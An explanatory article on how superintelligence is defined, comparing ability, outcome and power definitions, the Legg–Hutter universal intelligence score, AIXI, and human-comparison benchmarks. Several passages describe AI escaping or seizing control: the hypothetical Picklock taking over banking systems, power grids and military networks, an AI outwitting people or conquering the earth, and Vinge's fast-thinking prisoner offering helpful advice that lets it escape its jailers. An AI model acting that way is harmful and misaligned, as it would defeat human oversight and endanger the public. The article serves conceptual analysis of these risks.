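# Defining superintelligence: by level of ability or by consequences

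## What superintelligence means and three ways to define it

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of humans. The word usually refers to a future artificial intelligence (AI) system, though it could also apply to something other than a machine. Writers agree on this general meaning but differ on whether a system would qualify by outperforming people at mental tasks, by changing the world, or by having the power to change it.

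Superintelligence is hard to define partly because intelligence itself has no agreed definition. A survey from two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about advanced AI. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed the literature into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", quoted in the essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*. An agent here is anything, such as a person or a chess program, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal.

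The word has also spread well beyond research, and the people using it cannot all mean the same thing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Microsoft is pursuing a "Humanist Superintelligence", that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly prefers "superintelligence" as the name of the goal, and that campaigners issued a statement in late 2025 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a US executive order has since made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general.

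### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

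Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage at length and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

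Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. It wasn't, which counts against his forecast but not his definition, since the definition concerns only ability. His claims that the machine would start an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need to make require further premises, such as that better designs remain to be found and that somebody builds them.

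The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because he did not regard them as intellects and because they do much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

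In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes this version with Bostrom's explanation of it. The definition leaves open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious, because Bostrom was mainly interested in the causes and consequences of superintelligence. The book also divides superintelligence into fast, collective and higher-quality forms, and allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller's examples of the latter are Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi better than any human but does nothing else.

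The word "virtually" allows for domains where it is impossible to greatly exceed human performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play always secures at least a draw, so no intellect can greatly exceed a competent child. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* handles the same case by requiring that in every cognitive domain a system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

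Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is lower on the scale of ability than superintelligence, and most writers take it to mean AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The boundary is unclear in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that current models already exceed people in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI, and that the human standard rises as people get better tools. Many writers do not distinguish the terms, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) finds AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence used interchangeably.

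### Three kinds of definition

In a piece for the website Edge, Bostrom repeated Good's inference from ability to effects. He argued that superintelligence would be the last invention people needed to make because "by definition" it would be much better at inventing than they are. The definition guarantees that ability but not the laboratories, raw materials, permission or time to use it. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system far beyond human intelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. An author can argue for the effects separately, as Good did, or include them in the definition.

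Good and Bostrom give *ability definitions*, which classify a system as superintelligent based on how well it performs cognitive tasks, either on a formal measure or in comparison with people. Researchers usually test this performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems with each other and with humans.

A *consequence-based definition* defines superintelligence by its effects on the world, and it comes in two versions. A system meets an *outcome definition* only once the effects have occurred. The best-known example is "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system meets a *power definition* if it could cause the effects, whether or not it ever does.

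*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* argues for defining superintelligence by power, specifically by whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. An AI that met Good's definition could do this, but the definition requires more than is necessary. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except fine cooking would fail Good's definition but could still cure cancer or conquer the earth.

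Two hypothetical systems show how much the definitions differ. A company trains the first, Archive, tests it on every exam and research task anyone can devise, and finds that it beats the best human expert on each. Out of fear, the company then stores the only copy on a disconnected disk and never runs it again.

Archive meets an ability definition about as clearly as anything could. It fails an outcome definition and will keep failing it as long as the disk stays in its safe. Whether it meets a power definition depends on the circumstances in which "could" applies, which the definition's author has to state. Archive can do nothing as a file on a disk, so it doesn't qualify if only its present situation counts. It probably qualifies if the definition covers what it could do with an internet connection, a budget and some willing staff. Even then, the tests may not have measured abilities it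 would need to have real effects, such as winning someone's trust over months or recovering when a plan goes wrong.

The other hypothetical system, Picklock, can do only one thing, which is to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. It cannot write a letter, learn a board game or explain its own methods, but it can seize the world's banking systems, power grids and military networks on the same afternoon and keep control of them.

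Picklock falls far short of an ability definition because its abilities are narrow, like Deep Blue's. It meets a power definition, since whoever controls those networks can dictate terms to governments. It doesn't meet an outcome definition before someone switches it on, but it might within a week afterward.

A reader may object that Picklock is powerful without being intelligent. Defenders of power definitions have to take this seriously, because many unintelligent things defeat human wishes. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* mentions an airport train that carries a passenger to the wrong terminal and a virus that spreads despite every effort to stop it. The essay argues that neither outwits anyone, because neither achieves complex goals in a complex environment. Picklock is a harder case to classify. It beats human defenders who are thinking hard and adapting,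 which looks like outwitting them, but if a human operator picks the targets and makes the demands, much of the cunning belongs to the operator. The essay's definition also requires an AI to be *motivated* to outwit people as well as able to. Picklock has no aims of its own, so this condition would exclude it even though it is very dangerous.

### What a definition is for

Whether these verdicts are acceptable depends on what the definition is for. Forecasters need an event they can date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and distinguishes between a system showing a capability, people deploying it, and society changing as a result. These can happen decades apart, so a forecast with a vague target is close to meaningless.

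Sarma and colleagues' main illustration is a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. Both forecasts are now stale, and they had already moved by 13 and 48 years respectively since the survey a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between the two dates to deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability. That explanation is doubtful, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. The gap may mostly reflect how differently people respond to two descriptions of nearly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues also report that rephrasing a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. Small differences in a definition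 can therefore matter a great deal to a forecaster.

An analyst comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war needs to know what a system could do and who could stop it. Archive's test scores are only indirect evidence of this, and a watch list of systems with high general ability would omit Picklock. An outcome definition would include Picklock, but only after the damage was done. A power definition fits this purpose best, but it requires the analyst to estimate something that has not happened.

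Rules need a condition that a company can check before it acts and a court can check afterwards. Benchmarks give ability definitions numbers to check, but those numbers do not stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the top systems scoring near the maximum, and that test material from widely used benchmarks has ended up in training data. An outcome definition would give a court plenty of evidence but would not help prevent the outcome.

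Definitions also serve the people who write them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use working definitions fitted to their own plans and accounts of risk, with different commercial and regulatory implications. *Pathways to AGI* adds that if superintelligence is always defined as just beyond the current product, a company can market each benchmark gain as a step towards it while putting off questions about audits and liability. More evidence of ability does not settle disputes over definitions. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

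### Does Bostrom's "intelligence" keep one meaning?

Trouble also arises when a single argument needs its key word to do several jobs. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a December 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, brings this charge against Bostrom's book. The book states one definition of superintelligence, the post argues, but relies on three notions of intelligence:

- *Broad ability*: competence at all, or nearly all, of the mental tasks that people can do.
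- *A single quantity*: general mental effectiveness, measurable on one scale, much as IQ is supposed to be.
- *Planning skill*: being good at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The alleged switching starts in the argument for an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is a cognitive task. This step treats intelligence as broad ability. The next step assumes that the system's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This gives d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *I* is intelligence and *k* is a constant, so growth is exponential. But the equation requires intelligence to be a single quantity, and there may be no such quantity if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills.

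Bostrom goes on to argue that the system would acquire a set of "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation, strategy and technological research. According to the post, only broad ability makes that likely. Then comes the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. The post finds this believable of a pure planner. It finds it very hard to believe of a system that can also ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires as well as people do. The post's verdicts, which it concedes are subjective, come out like this:

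| Step in Bostrom's argument | Broad ability | A single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Very unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Very unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every step likely, and according to the post, this is fatal to the argument. A commenter replied that a system could improve itself along several dimensions at once, so the focus on a single quantity is misleading. The commenter also pointed out that people with great social skills and a talent for moral philosophy have had appalling aims.

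The complaint is strongest on growth. A list of skills can improve, but the skill AI design needs that improves most slowly may limit the rate, so exponential growth has to be shown with evidence about AI research. The complaint is weaker on the superpowers and the goals. Planning is a mental skill, so a system that met Bostrom's stated definition would be good at planning as well as everything else, and Bostrom can say so without changing the meaning of the word. The real disagreement about goals is whether a mind that can reflect on its goals tends to revise them, which no definition of intelligence will answer.

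## Definitions by level of ability

An ability definition treats superintelligence as a property of a system, so an examiner can look for it before the system has helped or hurt anyone. Archive, the system that beat every expert in testing and was then put in a safe, would qualify from the day its makers finished the tests. It would still qualify whether a hospital or a criminal gang used it. Morris and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, defend this approach in *Levels of AGI*. They recommend judging a system by its potential rather than its deployment, because requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles that are separate from what the system can do.

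Ability also comes in degrees, so people can track a system's progress from novice to world-class level. By contrast, a consequence such as an industrial revolution is hard to recognise in its first few years.

Judging by results also rewards luck. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter turn their one-sentence definition of intelligence into a formula, gives an example. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note by answering yes, and by the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player made the better choice on the evidence but got the worse result, so Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by performance across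 many situations, where such luck should average out.

Finally, an ability definition leaves open whether superintelligence would transform society. The claim that it would is an empirical one that could turn out to be false, whereas it is true by definition if "superintelligence" means AI that transforms society.

Defining superintelligence by level of ability requires a way to measure ability. Researchers have tried to measure it with a formula that doesn't refer to people, and by comparing machines with people directly.

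### The universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter's formula starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that selects the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward based on the same history. Almost any task fits this scheme. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this after a while and changes its guess.

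The next part of the definition is V(μ,π), the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Many researchers settle such cases by discounting later rewards at a chosen rate. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on such a choice, so they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V therefore lies between 0 and 1.

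There are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same weight would make the sum infinite, so Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

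This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that make the same kind of guess. Multiplying each environment's weight by the agent's expected reward there, and adding up over all computable environments, gives the universal intelligence score:

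Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

The score favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed. Picklock, which can only break into computer systems, would rank low for the same reason.

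The score also does not depend on how an agent works. A huge table of memorised answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. So would a machine that used enormous amounts of computing power, because Legg and Hutter do not think efficiency is part of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it *more* intelligent just because its brain is smaller. According to *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would instead give credit for using fewer resources, and would test agents in the kind of environment people face rather than in all possible ones.

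### AIXI and the limits of computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the score. AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent built for one particular environment can do better than AIXI there, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

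Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing an answer, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. A search can lower the estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but it generally cannot prove that the estimate is exact. Υ also sums over infinitely many environments, and a real test can only sample them.

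Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their score with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no pattern at all. No one can check for every pattern, so statisticians run a battery of tests and accept that a sequence could pass them all and still contain a pattern. If the tests were the definition, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed them and call it random. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should likewise state the ideal and leave approximation to the tests. One existing approximation was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which sets letter sequences to complete, such as "a, d, g, j", and grades their difficulty with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. The C-Test gave plausible results when people took it, but it only tests prediction, and an agent also has to act.

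The analogy with randomness is a good defence of the score as a definition, but superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of humans, and nobody knows what humans score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, noting that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sight and sound and that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, therefore use the score to illustrate levels of intelligence rather than to measure them. They imagine a continuum with AIXI at the top, human-level AGI somewhere below it, and superintelligence in between. Computable approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence.

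### How much the weights matter

Even if the score could be computed exactly, the ranking of agents could still depend on the weights. Suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, and that agent B is good at all of them, while agent A is slightly better than B at the simplest and hopeless at the other two. Agent A would rank higher only if the simplest task had enough weight.

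| Task | Complexity (bits) | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.225000 | 0.200000 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006250 | 0.028125 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.000098 | 0.000879 |
| Total | | | | | 0.231348 | 0.229004 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, 0.2313 to 0.2290, because the simplest task has eight times the weight of the next one. Most people would call B more intelligent.

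Each complexity in the table is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in, or more exactly on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose a different reference machine needs 6 bits to describe the first task and as many as before for the other two. The first task's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/64, and B now has the higher score, 0.0415 to 0.0204, although neither agent has changed.

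Switching between two given machines lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits, because a single program can translate every description from one machine to the other. Kolmogorov complexity therefore barely depends on the choice of machine when descriptions are long. The choice affects the weights much more, because each extra bit halves a weight. The four extra bits in the example cut a weight by a factor of 16, and a realistic translation program would be much longer than four bits.

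Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost without limit on the choice of machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. They then choose a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They use similar constructions to show that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of machine. AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the bottom score if the machine used to score it differs from the one used to build it. In the abstract, they call the measure "entirely subjective", though Hutter is one of its inventors.

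These machines are deliberately contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. This seems reasonable, but it requires a criterion for which machines count as simple or natural, and Leike and Hutter report that the most notable attempt to find one failed.

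The weighting also makes the score depend very little on the tasks people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. In ordinary computer text, 100 bits is about twelve characters. Performance on tasks such as running a clinical trial or negotiating a treaty will therefore barely affect the total, unless the reference machine happens to have a short code for them.

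In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski dispute the basis for the weighting, saying they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. People differ enormously over what "simple" means, and nature contains both simple and complex things at every scale, from particles to galaxies and from single cells to mammals. Dominitz and Manski accept that machine learning has good reasons to prefer simpler rules when making predictions from limited data, but those reasons concern how to learn and do not imply that the world is simple.

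Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone fixes a reference machine, so the objection's complaint about vagueness applies only to the choice of machine. Its complaint about foundations is harder to answer. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable with infinitely many environments, since weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero along any list of the environments. But this does not show that the weights should shrink in order of program length, let alone that each extra bit should halve them.

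Genewein and colleagues have a more practical reply. They don't use the score literally, and they say no precise threshold is needed as long as the gap between AGI and superintelligence is large. A change of reference machine can reverse a small gap, as the contest between A and B shows. It can also reverse a large one, since B's score is twice A's after the recoding but was lower before it. No reweighting can overturn a lead on every task. If B had also scored 0.95 on the first task, it would have won under any reference machine.

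No agent can have such a lead over all computable tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. The reply therefore works only for a restricted set of tasks, which Genewein and colleagues mention could be limited to those of current and future human interest. Restricting the set makes the comparison more robust, but it also makes the comparison depend on people, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

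### Comparing machines with people

Most ability definitions explicitly compare the machine with people, so they must specify which people it has to outperform, at which tasks, and by how much.

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match or outperform. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one reaches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent English writers. Morris and colleagues also label each system narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is both superhuman and general.

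The two labels work well for Deep Blue and Picklock. The scale has a ceiling, though, because no system can outperform more than 100% of people. A system that narrowly beats the best human at everything gets the same grade as one that does so by a huge margin. Percentiles are therefore useful for comparing AI systems up to human level, but not for comparing superintelligent ones.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "essentially" allows for some exceptions. "Significantly" requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, which is less of a problem in a public appeal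 than it would be in a law. "All humans" could mean each person individually or people working together, and these are very different standards. A system could outperform every individual and still be far less capable than people working together, since no individual can design an airliner alone.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage. A one-day AGI can review a scientific paper or negotiate a business deal, and a one-year AGI can do basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n humans working together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which can outdo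 all of humanity working for a year.

This definition has two adjustable quantities, whereas Morris and colleagues' scale has a highest level. Commenters on the post doubted that time is the right quantity to adjust. One noted that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year and does not split into parts. Another pointed out that a leading physicist's one-second answer can draw on decades of private thought. Ngo replied that questions chosen to match what one expert has been studying are not a fair comparison, and that original research lasting a month already counts as a one-month task. The reply is fair, but it means that a task's stated length can leave out most of the time it took to become able to do it.

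Genewein and colleagues choose a smaller group and a longer period. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also finish perhaps ten times faster, although it is disputed whether speed belongs in a definition. Their standard amounts to less than a million person-years of work, compared with eight billion for Ngo's. The difference in difficulty is surely much smaller than that ratio, because eight billion people could not usefully work on one problem.

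The 2010 date keeps the human standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without it, a group of humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer, so nothing would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough for their experts to do this from a 2010 start. The world's AI researchers did not manage it between 2010 and 2020, which gives that judgment some support.

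They also considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it for two reasons. It could be much harder to meet, because people might go on improving an AI's results long after the AI had overtaken them. The name could also mislead, because somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having, even if people could no longer contribute any useful thinking.

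The second reason is mostly an objection to the name, but the first is more serious because it concerns what the test measures. Suppose a system could do in a week what the world's cancer researchers would need a decade to do, but a few doctors could still improve its results by 5%. Under the obsolescence definition, the system would not be superintelligent, even though it plainly has intelligence far beyond that of humans, which is what the word is supposed to mean.

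Neither Ngo's comparison nor the DeepMind one can be run as an experiment, because nobody can recruit the people needed for the control group. The closest substitute is to test AI on a problem that a research community has already worked on for years. Genewein and colleagues mention an example in which AI runs at OpenAI constructed a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This is real evidence that AI got further than a field on one question. It is weaker evidence that AI can beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, because mathematicians do not work on such problems as one organised team, and it shows very little about "virtually all tasks".

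### A formula for "far beyond"

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn superhuman performance into something an auditor could calculate. The scale runs from AAI-0, for fixed scripts, to AAI-5, for superintelligence. An examiner divides a large set of tasks into families and has both the AI system and teams of human experts attempt them under the same conditions. For each family F, the margin is

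m(F) = (q_A(F) − q_H(F)) / σ(F)

where q_A and q_H are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, and σ is the standard error of the difference between them. To get σ, the examiner takes the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as covered if its margin reaches a published threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage, written Γ, is the share of families that count, and an AAI-5 system needs Γ of at least 0.95. Chojecki's text also requires the margin in *every* family, which would make coverage 100%, and says the lower figure remains as a reminder.

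The formula measures how confident the examiner can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is, so a trivial lead can pass while a large one fails. Suppose the AI leads the experts by 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005, so the margin is 2 and the family counts. Now suppose the AI leads by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, in a family of only five tasks, the smallest number that Chojecki allows. The standard error is 0.134, so the margin is 1.5 and the family does not count. To express "far beyond", the formula would also need a minimum lead.

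Chojecki adds five more conditions, several of which go beyond cognitive performance. The system must be economically dominant under common price limits, must keep finding and integrating new tools, and must not show sharply diminishing returns as it improves itself. A system that outthought every expert at enormous cost would not qualify, nor would one that could not improve itself, although *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* argues that a greatly superhuman machine would matter just as much if engineers had built it that way from the start. AAI-5 therefore mixes an ability definition with a partly economic one.

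Chojecki also proves that a system at level AAI-3, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in a finite time, assuming that its score on every scale keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate until it crosses the required threshold, and that its margin over the experts does the same. The result follows because anything that keeps rising at a minimum rate will cross any finite threshold. Whether real systems improve like that is an open question.

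Every definition in this group also needs a way to tell which performance is better, because "outperform humans" has no clear meaning on a task that nobody can score. Dominitz and Manski describe a case where scoring may be impossible. Recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. The data don't show how the other 98% will vote, and interviewing more people at the same response rate doesn't fix this. An analyst has to make an assumption about the missing people, and different reasonable assumptions lead to different forecasts. The election result eventually shows which forecasts of the total were right, but in many medical and policy decisions nobody ever sees what the alternative treatment would have done. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI is on course to beat people at such problems.

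### Does ability fit on one scale?

Hernández-Orallo, the inventor of the C-Test, doubts that intelligence is one thing. In a 2017 post on the Cambridge Blog, he describes it as a conglomerate of behavioural features and notes that the animal kingdom has no gold standard of intelligence. He still thinks measurement is urgent, because people cannot judge the dangers of superintelligence well without it. If he is right, any single score summarizes a profile of features and depends on how they are averaged.

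Chojecki makes that choice openly. Chojecki's scale rates a system on ten aspects, such as planning, memory and coordination, and combines the ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a system scores 0.95 on nine aspects and 0.05 on the tenth, and all ten have equal weight, its ordinary average is 0.86, which looks excellent, but its geometric mean is 0.71. A zero on any aspect with a weight above zero would reduce the whole index to zero. The index suits someone who thinks that superintelligence must be general, but would be a very poor fit for someone worried about Picklock.

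The AI systems of 2026 have uneven abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, puts the same model at about 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long, messy, multi-step work on a computer's command line. That was still ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%).

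These figures show how much an overall score would depend on the choice of tests. An average of the first two results would put GPT-6 Astra at 99%, with hardly any room to show improvement. Adding the third would lower the average to about 85%, although the model would be unchanged, as agents A and B were by the recoding. The figures do not prove that the model is better at mathematics than at command-line work, because a harder test lowers everyone's score, and percentages from different tests are therefore not on a common scale.

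How a single test is set up also matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize. MindStudio explains in a blog post that the adapter used to get this score lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio considers this a reasonable way to test a model if the products people use work the same way, but it objects to OpenAI's chart, which compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

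Legg and Hutter's framework helps to explain why the adapter matters. In their formula, the agent π is the whole rule that leads from past events to the next action. The same model follows a different rule when it can consult its earlier reasoning than when it cannot, so the two versions count as different agents and can earn different scores. This weakens the claim that ability does not depend on who deploys a system, because ability belongs to the complete agent, including whatever memory, tools and computing budget its operator provides. If Archive's makers claimed that it beats every expert, they would have to specify the set-up in which it did so. Someone who took the disk and ran the model with better tools might have a more capable system than the one they tested.

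## Whether better thinking differs from more thinking

An operator can improve an AI system's results without changing the model, by running it faster, running more copies of it, or letting it make more attempts at each problem. These methods increase the *quantity* of thinking. The *quality* of thinking means which patterns and ideas a system can find with a realistic amount of effort. If enough quantity can always replace quality, a superintelligence could be human-level AI running on a very large number of computers. Otherwise, a system could have far more computing power than its rivals and still miss ideas that they would find.

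### From Vinge's dog to Bostrom's three forms

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed, for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight, but suggested that rewiring the mind before speeding it up might give a different result. Vinge called a faster version of a human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and anything beyond that "strong superhumanity", but admitted that it was hard to say what the strong kind would be like.

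Even the weak kind of superintelligence, which thinks faster than humans but no better, would be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. One week for the jailers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, enough time to come up with helpful advice that would also let the prisoner escape.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group, summarises a similar division in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary ones. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that a quality superintelligence must be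 at least as fast as a typical human mind.

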